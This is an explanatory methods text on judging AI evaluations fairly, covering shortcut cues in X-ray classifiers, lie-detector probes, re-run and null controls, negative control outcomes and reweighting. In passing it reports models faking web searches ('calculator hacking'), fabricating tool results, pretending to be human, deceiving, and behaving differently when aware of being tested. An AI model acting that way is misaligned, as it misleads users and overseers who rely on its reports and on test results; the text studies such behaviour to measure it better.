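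SAP-RPT-1-OSS clearly leaks membership information, although the blind model reproduces 0.19 of its 0.49 lead over chance. The result for TabDPT is weaker. It beats chance comfortably, but with a simpler classifier its AUC was 0.675, below the blind model's 0.686.

The excess is only an approximate measure of leakage, because the same quirk in a table may affect the two models differently. In a harder test, where the auditor knows only non-members, SAP-RPT-1-OSS scored 0.652 and the blind model 0.442. Wahdany and colleagues report the difference of 0.21 as the real signal, but SAP-RPT-1-OSS scored only 0.15 above chance. It seems safer to require a score above both the blind model's and chance.

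### X-rays with the lungs hidden

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained neural networks to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays and reported accuracies above 90%. Most took their COVID-19 images from one public repository and their comparison images from older collections. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, describe a team that reported 98% accuracy on 50 images from the repository and 50 healthy ones from a collection of children's X-rays. A network could do well on that test by recognising children. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* excluded children from its comparison groups because the youngest patient in its COVID-19 images was 20.

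The images contained other cues besides age. According to *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), many of the COVID-19 images in common use came from PDFs of published papers and had been processed in unknown ways. Dates, letters and arrows in the corners of X-rays could also reveal their source.

Maguolo and Nanni blacked out the centre of each X-ray, hiding most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections each image came from. With the largest black square, it separated the COVID-19 repository from each of the other three collections with an AUC of 0.93 to 0.99. With so little of the lungs visible, the network can hardly have been diagnosing lung disease. A team that had gathered its own COVID-19 and healthy images reported an AUC of only 0.80 with the lungs visible, which may be closer to what X-rays can show.

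Maguolo and Nanni also tested the network on a comparison collection left out of its training, again with the lungs hidden. The AUC for recognising COVID-19 images fell to between 0.62 and 0.68 for two of the collections, and to between 0.36 and 0.42 for the children's X-rays. A score that far below 0.5 also shows that the groups differ. The network had learned to recognise the other two collections and labelled nearly everything else as COVID-19, and the children's X-rays resembled those two collections even less than the real COVID-19 images did.

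*Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients* (Del Tejo Catalá et al., 2021) proposes a more gradual version. The evaluator starts with the whole image and hides more and more of the lungs, retraining the network at each step. On an unbiased dataset, the AUC should fall to 0.5. The evaluator can also start with only the lungs visible and gradually reveal the background, which shouldn't improve the result. Expecting an AUC of 0.5 may be slightly too strict even for images from a single hospital. If staff X-ray the sickest patients in bed, for example, the background will contain some real information about who is ill.

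Hiding the background didn't solve the problem for the networks in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*. Networks trained on one popular collection did as well as before when they were given only the lungs, apparently because the sources also differed in contrast and noise. One of them detected 80% of the COVID-19 cases in new images from the same collection but only 43% in images from another.

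### Lie detectors and their examples

Many lie detectors for language models are *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is honest. To train and test them, researchers need both honest and deceptive answers. An easy way to get these is to instruct the model to be honest in some conversations and to deceive in others, but then the label can be predicted from the instruction alone.

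In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on true answers from models acting as helpful assistants and false answers from the same models acting as characters such as a flat-earther. A blind baseline given only the instructions would have an AUC of 1. On one model, most earlier probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. The researchers then placed the true and false answers after the same flat-earther instructions. One probe fell from 0.862 to 0.438 and another from 0.901 to 0.328, although two others lost less than 0.02.

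Scores below 0.5 suggest that a probe is responding to a cue that now goes with the wrong answer. After the flat-earther instructions, the true answer is also the one that breaks the instructions. To test this explanation, von Klinski and colleagues wrote questions whose correct answer broke a formatting rule and whose wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4, and the exception had ranked answers backwards in other tests. A new probe, trained on examples that included instructions to give false answers, scored 0.976 with the flat-earther and similar characters and 1.000 on the formatting test. There are probably more cues to find. On another model, an older probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for known cues, but only 0.171 when both true and false answers followed the same instructions.

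Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows the ambiguity with a small game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be measuring either. When tested on conversations with rivals, such a probe had an AUC of 0.006 for the true bit. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. It had about twice as many training examples, but its score still shows that the model's activity contained the true bit all along. A researcher who saw only the 0.006 might have concluded that the model had learned to hide the truth.

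Format can cause the same problem. Some researchers use probes to check whether a model internally distinguishes tests from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on standard test questions and real users' requests, matched for length. When she rewrote the users' requests in the format of test questions, the probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone had almost no effect. A second probe, trained on both formats in both groups, misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests. However, its real-use examples all came from one source and its test examples from others, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources. A blind baseline trained on the same text could help show whether that was possible.

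Some researchers report such baselines. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with a classifier based on word frequencies. For the model Gemma, the word classifier had AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, within 0.03 of the probes. For Llama, the probes' AUCs were 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifier's. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a similar baseline did significantly worse than the probe, so word statistics alone don't explain that probe's success.

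The text of a conversation may also legitimately reveal a lie, for example when the model contradicts something it was told earlier. Using that text is fine if the aim is to catch such lies, but it is a problem if researchers expect the detector to work on lies that leave no trace in the text. Existing detectors are especially likely to fail on those lies, according to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026). The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed deception from truthful answers with AUCs of 0.90 to 1.00, but its AUCs for spontaneous deception were between 0.53 and 0.72. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive test answers were spontaneous, so an overall average would mostly hide the failure.

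### Why better examples are hard to find

The checklist in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) recommends matching honest and deceptive examples on topic, length, tone and style, and adding honest examples that share the surface features of deceptive ones. When they tried this on two published probes, the probes flagged 87% to 100% of the honest examples of sarcasm, of a game called "wrong answers only", and of actors reciting a line. The probes flagged less than 36% of the examples in which the model translated or paraphrased somebody else's lie.

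Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. Gupta and colleagues count a model playing a medieval peasant with false beliefs as honest, because it isn't trying to fool anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count false statements by a model playing a medieval physician as lies, because they may mislead users whatever the model's reason. A probe that treats both cases the same way could therefore pass one test and fail the other, and matching can't settle which label is right.

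Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have the clearly labelled examples they need to test deception detectors, in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. Many test scenarios ask a model to play a character with a reason to lie, and the model may respond as if it were writing fiction. Most of the models they asked rated the scenarios in MASK, a widely used honesty test, as much less plausible than instructions written by real developers. If a test set took its deceptive examples from invented scenarios and its honest examples from real conversations, a detector could succeed just by recognising the invented scenarios.

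Researchers can instead label an answer as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. But Smith and colleagues point out that deception the reasoning doesn't mention would then count as honest, and that a program that only searched for mentions of deception might do as well as a real detector. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares lies only with honest answers from the same condition, so one cue, an earlier example of the model's hidden behaviour, can't by itself separate the two groups.

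### From separation to a gap in results

Two sets of prompts may differ in difficulty even if a classifier can't separate them. The classifier may be too simple, the sample too small, or the difference confined to a few unusual cases, as in LAION-MI. The harm rates of the two sets can differ by at most 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on equal numbers of prompts from each. In the chatbot example, difficulty is the only relevant difference and the best accuracy is 70%, so the gap could be up to 40 points. The actual gap is 14 points, because the harm rate is only 35 points higher for hard prompts than for easy ones, and 0.4 × 35 = 14.

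However, the evaluator only knows the accuracy of the classifier they trained, and another might be much more accurate. Even with the best classifier, ruling out small gaps takes a lot of data. The helpful intervention in the chatbot example had a real effect of 3 points. The population gap is guaranteed to be no larger than that only if the best classifier is at most 51.5% accurate, and the evaluator needs about 4,400 held-out prompts for 51.5% to be two standard errors above guessing.

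Groups that can be told apart don't necessarily give different results. If all the control's prompts mention March and all the arms' prompts mention April, a classifier will separate them perfectly, but the population gap may be zero. Similarly, a blind baseline that matches a probe shows only that the probe could have relied on the cue. Changing only the cue, as Devbunova did with format, tests this more directly.

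For a results table, the evaluator can check whether the difference between the groups matters by sorting the control's prompts by how closely they resemble the arms' prompts. If the control's harm rate stays about the same throughout, the difference the classifier found is probably unimportant. If the rate falls as the resemblance increases, the arms probably had easier prompts, and the evaluator may be able to correct for this by giving more weight to the control's most similar prompts. When the groups separate perfectly, as with March and April, the control has no prompts like the arms', so the evaluator has to run the control on the arms' prompts.

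## Re-running the control and adding arms that should do nothing

If the old model or method is still available, the strongest check is to run the control again on the arms' own cases, with the same scorer and settings. This supplies the missing A₀(P), so the evaluator can measure the population gap directly. In the chatbot example, the control would score about 12% instead of 26%, which would show which arm does nothing and which does harm.

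It's best to shuffle every combination of prompt and condition into one queue, so that a software update halfway through affects all the conditions equally. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT, the typical rate varied more while one model was in service than it changed from that model to the next. OpenAI was also updating the models' standing instructions, so changes in users' requests may explain only part of this drift. Whoever scores the answers shouldn't know which condition produced them.

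### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

When the control and an arm answer the same prompts, only the prompts on which they differ affect the comparison. Let b be the share of prompts on which only the control gives a harmful answer, and c the share on which only the arm does. The arm's improvement is b − c, and with n prompts its standard error is

√[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement of d at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs roughly

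n = 8(b + c) / d²

The helpful intervention in the chatbot example lowers the harm rate from 12% to 9%, so d is 0.03. With separate prompts for each condition, the evaluator needs about 1,700 per condition. With shared prompts, the number depends on how consistently the chatbot fails. If each answer is an independent draw at the rate for its difficulty level, the two conditions differ on 16% of prompts and the evaluator needs about 1,400. If mostly the same prompts fail each time and the conditions differ on only 5%, about 440 are enough. A pilot run on 200 prompts gives a rough estimate of b + c. With eight arms and the two-sided version of Dunnett's stricter threshold, the 8 in the formula becomes about 12.

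Re-running the control alongside three arms makes the test a third larger, and alongside eight arms it makes the test an eighth larger. A team that can't run the full control can still run it on 200 of the arms' prompts, chosen at random. The control's score would then have a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is too large to measure a 3-point effect but small enough to reveal a 14-point gap easily.

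OpenAI used a concurrent control when it replayed its staff's coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. On the same 54,218 tasks, its monitor flagged Sol for serious misbehaviour 73 times and Astra 34 times. If the monitor never flagged both models on the same task, they differed on 107 tasks, and the 73 to 34 split is 3.8 standard errors from even. Any overlap would remove the same number from both counts and make the split more lopsided, so chance is a poor explanation.

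Even on the same tasks, the two models can react differently to being tested. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it was being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is reassuring, but the filter only catches awareness that the models put into words.

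### Entering the control twice

An *A/A test* runs the control a second time, as if it were a new arm. Since the two are identical, any difference beyond chance must come from the test. For example, the judge may favour the first answer it reads, or one copy may have run at the wrong temperature. With 1,400 shared prompts and independent answers, two copies of the chatbot's control should score within about 2.2 points of each other 95% of the time. If they differ by 6 points, the evaluator has to find the fault before interpreting any other result.

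Two copies on the same new prompts will agree even if those prompts are easier than the old ones, so this test can't detect a population gap. To detect one, the evaluator compares the control's new score with its old one, preferably by running the control first on its *old* prompts with the present setup and then on the arms' prompts. Suppose the copied score of 26% became 18% in the first run and 12% in the second. The new scorer, settings or software would then account for 8 points of the gap and the easier prompts for the other 6. In the original example, where only the prompts changed, the first run would return about 26%.

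### Simulating a model that is already in use

Williams and colleagues split their forecasting errors in a similar way. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, they had it write new replies in GPT-5.2's past conversations. After GPT-5.4's release, they also had it write new replies in its own past conversations, which they called *same-model resampling*. Because the model and the conversations then match real use, any difference from GPT-5.4's real rate must come from the test environment or chance. The difference between the two simulations of GPT-5.4 shows the effect of the changed prompts.

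Williams and colleagues expressed each error as the larger rate divided by the smaller. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference, since corrected, between the software they used to generate replies and the software in the real product.

The largest forecast error for GPT-5.4 concerned *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had done a search. GPT-5.2 did this in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies in real use. The simulated GPT-5.4 did it in 1.7, which suggested a fall of 85%. After release, GPT-5.4's real rate was 35.2, more than three times GPT-5.2's rate and 21 times the forecast.

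We can roughly estimate how much of this error came from the environment. If changed prompts account for at most a factor of 2.5 of the error, re-running GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would have shown at most about 4.3 cases per 100,000. The environment must then have hidden at least 88% of the calculator hacking.

Nobody could have run that check before release, because GPT-5.4 had no real conversations yet, but GPT-5.2 had plenty. If the environment suppressed GPT-5.2's calculator hacking by the same factor of about 8, its rate in a re-run would have been about 1.3 cases per 100,000. GPT-5.4's 1.7 would then have looked like a slight rise, too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5.2's fall from 11.0 to 1.3 would have been the more useful warning. In 200,000 replies, that is a drop from 22 cases to about 3.

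For harassment, Williams and colleagues reported a GPT-5.2 rate of 56.0 per 100,000 in real use and 37.6 in simulation, and a simulated GPT-5.4 rate of 36.5. Comparing the simulated GPT-5.4 with the real GPT-5.2 suggests a 35% fall, whereas comparing the two simulations suggests a 3% fall. The rate in real use rose by 13%, so re-running the control removed most of the false improvement but didn't reveal the increase.

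Re-running the control doesn't always improve a forecast. For the 27 changes in disallowed content, comparing the new model's simulated rate with the old model's simulated rate was right about the direction of 20, and comparing it with the old model's real rate was also right about 20. The re-run seems to matter most when the test environment strongly distorts the behaviour, as it did with calculator hacking.

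### What OpenAI changed in its system cards

The system card for GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gives two sets of rates for the control, GPT-5.4, one from real use and one from same-model resampling. OpenAI cites the differences as a sign that its estimates are sometimes significantly biased. The choice of rates also affects the conclusion. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, noted that GPT-5.5 more often pretended to be human and gave overconfident answers, but fabricated fewer tool results. thezvi judged the results "a wash overall" compared with the resampled GPT-5.4.

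The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compare one simulation with another. OpenAI had changed its simulation considerably since the earlier card, so comparing estimates across the two cards would be badly misleading. The earlier card estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in 56 of every 100,000 replies, and the later one estimated 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent fall of 85%. When OpenAI ran both models through the new simulation, the only significant changes in disallowed content were a 40% rise in sexual content and a fall of about 40% in unsafe replies about mental health.

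OpenAI also re-ran GPT-5.5 on its own conversations to test the new simulation. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as deception. For each category, OpenAI calculated how large an error could plausibly arise by chance alone, which makes the exercise work like an A/A test. Most of the errors for disallowed content were within that range, but several for misaligned behaviour were outside it.

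The simulated GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that result is reassuring only if the new simulation can reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

Realistic simulation is harder when the model can edit files or search the web, because the simulated tools have to respond as the real ones would. For coding tasks, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, close to chance, once the imitating model could consult the original files, the original conversation and records of past tool responses. OpenAI reports that, with these additions, GPT-5.4's simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were just about within the error bars of its real ones.

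### Arms that should do nothing

A *null arm* follows the same procedure as the other arms but leaves out the part that is supposed to work. If the interventions are safety instructions added to the prompt, the null arm could be a neutral text of equal length, such as a paragraph about the history of bridges. If the intervention is *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern, or direction, to the model's internal activity while it writes, the null arm adds a random direction of the same strength.

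If the null arm beats a copied control, the comparison would probably make any arm look good. The Teslas with neither Autopilot nor active safety features were an accidental null arm. If the null arm also beats a control re-run on the same prompts, the population gap can't be the reason, and the ingredient it shares with the other arms probably has an effect. Suppose the re-run control gives harmful answers to 12% of prompts, the neutral text lowers that to 10% and the safety instructions lower it to 9%. Adding any text of that length then accounts for 2 of the 3 points, and what the instructions say accounts for the other 1.

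A single random direction may happen to help or hurt, so it's better to test many. If the chosen direction works no better than a random one, it has a 1 in 20 chance of beating all 19 random directions, by the same reasoning as the 1/(K + 1) rule for inert arms. This holds only if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing results on the test prompts. Random steering can also make a model write nonsense, which a judge may count as harmless, so the evaluator should check that the null arm still gives useful answers to ordinary questions.

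### Outcomes that the arms cannot change

A *negative control outcome* is a result that the intervention can't affect but that the suspected bias would. *Negative controls and how to use them* follows a 2010 framework by Lipsitch and colleagues, and recommends deciding in advance which bias to look for and which way it should push the result. For example, some safety filters check a chatbot's draft answer before the user sees it. Such a filter can't affect what the chatbot drafts, so if 12% of the arm's drafts are harmful against 26% of the control's answers, the difference comes from the prompts or the scoring. The drafts also supply A₀(P) without a separate run of the control, provided the chatbot is otherwise the same.

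*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes a study of flu vaccination in older people. Vaccinated people went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people, by nearly the same margin before the flu season as during it. A flu vaccine can't prevent flu when hardly any is circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

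Pálinkás and Sándor (2022), in *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination in Preventing All-Cause Mortality among Adults*, applied this check to six vaccines with one control, the unvaccinated adults of Hungary. The country had 91 COVID-19 deaths a day from April to 20 June 2021 and about one a day from then until mid-August, so the vaccines could have prevented very few deaths in the second period. The table gives the all-cause death rate of vaccinated people relative to unvaccinated people, adjusted for age, sex, chronic illness and other factors.

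| Vaccine | Relative death rate, epidemic | Relative death rate, quiet period | Apparent reduction in deaths | Corrected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik V | 0.098 | 0.221 | 90% | 56% |
| AstraZeneca | 0.129 | 0.317 | 87% | 59% |
| Sinopharm | 0.147 | 0.312 | 85% | 53% |
| Janssen | 0.174 | 0.707 | 83% | 75% |
| Moderna | 0.187 | 0.438 | 81% | 57% |
| Pfizer | 0.197 | 0.384 | 80% | 49% |

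All six vaccines beat the control even in the quiet period, when they had almost nothing to protect against. Pálinkás and Sándor corrected for this by dividing each vaccine's epidemic rate by its quiet-period rate. All six still reduced deaths, but by less, and the order changed, with Sputnik V and Janssen swapping first and fourth place. The order could change because each vaccine had its own recipients, and some groups were healthier than others. In the chatbot example every arm had the same prompts, so the gap between the arms and the control couldn't affect the ranking.

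The correction assumes that vaccinated people's health advantage was the same in both periods. That is doubtful, because the share of adults who were fully vaccinated rose from 9% at the start of the epidemic period to 56% at the start of the quiet one.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Vaccination and Non–COVID-19 Mortality Risk*, tried to make the groups more alike by choosing Americans unvaccinated against COVID-19 who had recently had a flu shot. Even so, people who had completed a course of one of three COVID-19 vaccines died from other causes at 31% to 54% of the unvaccinated group's rate. Some of these deaths may have been caused by undiagnosed COVID-19, which the vaccines could prevent, so the outcome may not have been a perfect negative control.

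*Negative controls* points out that a difference in a negative control outcome may come from a bias, such as measurement error, that doesn't affect the main comparison. Finding no difference doesn't rule out bias, because two opposing biases can cancel.

### Counting the cases that went missing

Even if every condition starts with the same prompts, some answers may be missing from the results because the model times out or the judge returns an error. Suppose an inert arm and the control each get 1,000 of the chatbot prompts, 200 of them hard, and half of the arm's answers to the hard prompts are so long that they crash the judge. The arm's score is then based on 800 easy prompts and 100 hard ones, which gives 8.9% instead of 12%, so the inert arm appears to help as much as the intervention that really works.

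The check is to count the cases in each group at the start and at the end. In online experiments, where a company randomly divides its users between versions of a product, an unexpected imbalance in these counts is called a *sample ratio mismatch*. Fabijan and colleagues catalogued its causes in 2019. If a company splits its users evenly but ends up with 10,000 in one group and 9,000 in the other, the imbalance is more than 7 standard errors from an even split. The company should find the cause before looking at any other result.

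Dropping the missing prompts from every condition makes the comparison fair again, since the control would also score 8.9% on the remaining 900. But we then learn little about hard prompts. It's better to repair the judge and score the lost answers, or to report how the conclusion would change if those answers were all harmful.

Exclusions can cause the same problem. The Hungarian study left out about a million partly vaccinated people in the epidemic period, including some who died before the vaccine counted as effective, but only 190,000 in the quiet period. Dividing one period's result by the other's may not cancel the effect of such unequal exclusions.

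### Using another arm as the reference

The evaluator can also recalculate the table with one of the arms as the reference. This requires no new runs and cancels any gap the arms share, but if the reference is an ordinary arm, the evaluator can't tell whether all the arms work or none does. A null arm is the best reference because it has been through the same process and should have no effect.

Changing the reference doesn't help when the arms have different populations. In Hungary's quiet period, Sputnik V recipients had a death rate about 42% lower than Pfizer recipients. The choice of vaccine can hardly have caused that difference, because there was so little COVID-19 to prevent.

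### Reading the checks together

Several rows of this table may apply to the same evaluation. Each row applies only if the results differ by more than chance would explain, or agree closely enough to rule out a difference that matters.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The arms beat the copied control but match the re-run control | Population gap | Withdraw the claim and report the re-run score |
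| The arms beat the re-run control, and the null arm doesn't | A real effect on these cases | Check that the cases resemble the target population |
| The arms and the null arm beat the re-run control equally | A shared ingredient, such as the extra text | Use the null arm as the reference and try a different null arm |
| Two copies of the control differ | A fault in the order, settings or scoring | Repair the test before interpreting anything else |
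| The control no longer gets its old score on its old cases | A changed scorer, setting or test environment | Rescore the saved answers, then compare the settings |
| One arm has lost more cases than the others | Errors or exclusions that depend on the answers | Recover the lost cases or score them as failures |
| An outcome that the arms can't affect also improves | Ambiguous: a population gap, a separate bias, or an outcome that the arms can affect after all | Re-run the control and try a second such outcome |
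| The arms beat the re-run control on cases that it had failed before | Ambiguous: a real effect, selection, or both | Repeat the test on cases chosen without looking at any model's answers |
| The arms beat the re-run control but mention being tested more often | Ambiguous: better behaviour, or better behaviour only in tests | Make the test more realistic and compare it with behaviour after release |
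| The null arm scores between the control and the other arms, with wide error bars | Ambiguous: any mixture of a shared ingredient and separate effects | Run more cases, using the sample-size formula |

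## Adjusting the comparison when the control cannot be re-run

Sometimes nobody can run the control again. A company may have retired the old model, or the control may be a group of patients whose treatment ended years ago. The evaluator then has to estimate A₀(P), the control's result on the arms' cases, from the control's results on other cases, or estimate how the arms would have done on the control's population.

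*Standardisation* means recomputing results as if all groups had the same mix of cases. Suppose the report on the chatbot's control gives only its overall score of 26% and mentions that 60% of its prompts were hard. The evaluator can't break the 26% down, but has every answer from the arms and can give those the control's mix. This means sorting the arms' prompts into easy and hard by the same rule as the old report, finding each arm's harm rate for each kind, and averaging the rates using the control's shares:

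standardised rate = Σ (arm's rate on kind z) × (share of kind z in the control's set)

For the inert arm, that is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%.

| What the arm does | Original score | Score with the control's mix | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers both rates by a quarter | 9% | 19.5% | −6.5 |
| Nothing | 12% | 26% | 0 |
| Raises both rates by a quarter | 15% | 32.5% | +6.5 |

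The inert arm now shows no effect, and the harmful arm loses to the control.

If the old report also gives the control's rates for easy and hard prompts separately, the evaluator can instead reweight those rates to match the arms' mix of prompts. The control's overall rate is then 12%, and the three arms' effects are −3, 0 and +3 points, as in the original chatbot table.

Standardising can make the scores less precise. If each arm answered 1,000 prompts, only 200 of them were hard, but those 200 now make up 60% of the arm's score. The inert arm's standard error is about 2.1 points, compared with 1.3 if it had answered 600 hard prompts and 400 easy ones.

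### Weighting

Weighting gives the same answer by counting some prompts more than others. Each control prompt is weighted by its kind's share of the arms' set divided by that kind's share of the control's set, which gives the control the arms' mix. Easy prompts get a weight of 80%/40% = 2, and hard ones get 20%/60% = 1/3. Suppose the control gave 20 harmful answers to 400 easy prompts and 240 to 600 hard ones. The weighted count is 20 × 2 + 240 × 1/3 = 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

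Real prompts differ in features such as topic, language and length, so grouping them by every feature would leave most groups nearly empty. Instead, the classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can estimate the probability that a prompt with given features belongs to the arms' set. This probability is called the *propensity score*, e. When the sets are the same size, each control prompt gets the weight e/(1 − e). An easy prompt has a 2/3 chance of coming from the arms' set, so its weight is again 2, and a hard prompt has a 1/4 chance, so its weight is 1/3.

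If the measured features account for every relevant difference, adjusting for the propensity score alone removes the resulting bias. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, credit this result to Rosenbaum and Rubin (1983). The scores have to be accurate probabilities, though, and a classifier can rank prompts well while getting the probabilities wrong.

Many researchers now combine weighting with a model that predicts the control's results. Suppose the model predicts that the control fails on 10% of easy prompts and 30% of hard ones. Its forecast for the arms' set is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30% = 14%. On the control's own prompts, the true rates were 5 points lower for easy prompts and 10 points higher for hard ones. Weighted to the arms' mix, these errors average 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 10 = −2 points, which corrects the forecast to 12%. If the model is right,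 its errors average zero under any weights, so wrong weights don't change the forecast. Statisticians call the method *doubly robust* because it works if either the model or the weights are right.

### What the adjustment assumes

Both parts assume that the evaluator has measured all the relevant differences. For the chatbot, this means the control would fail equally often on the hard prompts in either set. Imbens and Xu call this assumption *unconfoundedness*, and the evaluator cannot confirm it directly from the data. If professional testers wrote the old hard prompts and ordinary users wrote the new ones, the label "hard" may cover two different kinds of prompt.

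Even a characteristic recorded in both groups may not mean the same thing in each. The FDA gives the example of alcohol use, which doctors describe in different ways. Two patients who drink the same amount can end up in different categories, and adjusting for alcohol use would then treat them as if they drank different amounts.

The other assumption, *overlap*, is that every kind of case in the arms' set also appears in the control's. If a tenth of the arms' prompts contain images and the control was run only on text prompts, no weighting of the control's results can show how it would have handled images. A prediction model will still produce a figure, by extrapolating from text. When the target is the arms' population, the control's set can include kinds of prompts that the arms' set lacks without violating the assumption.

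The usual remedy is *trimming*, which means dropping cases that have no counterpart in the other group. Trimming can reduce precision surprisingly little. Imbens and Xu consider a comparison of 185 treated people with 15,922 controls. By their formula, discarding 99% of the controls would raise the standard error by only about 40%, because the small treated group already limits precision. But if cases are dropped from the arms, the result applies only to the cases that remain.

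Good balance on average is not enough either, as the unusual captions in LAION-MI showed after its makers had matched the two groups.

### Linking through shared items

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils take a different exam each year. In *test equating*, the two exams share some questions. Suppose pupils averaged 60% last year and 66% this year. If both groups averaged 12 out of 20 on the shared questions, the new exam was probably easier. If this year's pupils also did better on the shared questions, at least part of the rise is probably real.

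Shared prompts can link a retired model to new arms in the same way, provided somebody saved its answers. On the shared prompts, the evaluator can compare the control and the arms directly. An *item response model* extends the comparison to the remaining prompts by giving each prompt i a difficulty bᵢ and each model j a safety level θⱼ:

probability of a harmful answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(bᵢ − θⱼ))

In this statistical model, the odds of a harmful answer differ between two language models by the same factor on every prompt. Suppose the shared prompts are equally difficult, and the control gives harmful answers on 20% of them and an arm on 11.1%. The odds are 1 to 4 for the control and 1 to 8 for the arm, so the control's are twice as high. If the arm gives harmful answers 5% of the time on a new prompt, the control's predicted rate is 9.5%. If the arm's rate is 50%, the control's predicted rate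 is 67%.

The item response model assumes that all systems find the same prompts difficult. If systems have different weaknesses and the shared prompts came from the control's failures, the control will look unsafe on those prompts, and the item response model will underestimate its safety on every other prompt. The comparison also fails if developers trained the newer systems on the shared prompts, which would inflate their scores much as coaching on old questions inflated school test scores.

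ForecastBench, which scores AI systems' forecasts, uses a simpler adjustment. For a yes-or-no question, the *Brier score* is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the difficulty-adjusted version as

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

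For questions drawn from datasets, ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of all the systems on the benchmark. Suppose system A averages 0.10 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.08, system B averages 0.18 on questions with an average difficulty of 0.20, and the reference difficulty is 0.14. The adjusted scores are 0.16 for A and 0.12 for B, so B is the better forecaster despite its worse raw score. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the average adjusted score into an index, 100 × (1 − √score), which gives A 60 and B about 65.

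This adjustment works only if enough systems answer overlapping sets of questions. If one group of systems had answered only the old questions and another group only the new ones, we couldn't tell from the scores alone whether a rise came from better systems or easier questions.

Human forecasters often choose their own questions, so they can improve their raw scores by picking easy ones. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) therefore subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) subtracts the score the crowd's median forecast at the time would have earned. The crowd acts as a concurrent control, but it is a stronger control on questions that attract experts, which puts forecasters who pick those questions at a disadvantage.

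Adjustment is more reliable when the evaluator designed the selection. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark of questions about simulated worlds, deliberately over-samples questions whose true probability is near one half. Its designers know how many candidates each chosen question represents, so they can calculate the weights instead of estimating them. Weighting barely changed the 24 models' ranking or their average error, which rose from 0.141 to 0.143. But the error of a control that always answers 50% rose from 0.075 to 0.096. The control still beat the average model, but its lead shrank by more than a quarter. An evaluator who checks only whether weighting changes the arms' scores and order could miss this.

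### Anchored comparisons

Two studies with no shared cases may still share a reference arm. Suppose an old study found that a safety filter, since retired, cut a chatbot's harmful answers from 26% to 13%, and a new study finds that another filter cuts the same chatbot's harmful answers from 12% to 8%. The unfiltered chatbot is the reference arm in both studies, but its rate was 26% in one and 12% in the other. If the samples were large, chance would not explain that gap, so the prompts or the test conditions must have differed. The new filter's lower rate therefore doesn't show that it works better than the old one.

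An *anchored comparison* uses each filter's effect relative to its own study's reference arm. The old filter halved the rate, and the new one cut it by a third. If the old filter also halved the rate on the new prompts, it would have scored about 6% there. If it always removed 13 points instead, its predicted score would be −1%, which is impossible. The evaluator has to decide which measure of the effect is likely to stay constant, and the choice matters most when the rates in the reference arms are far apart.

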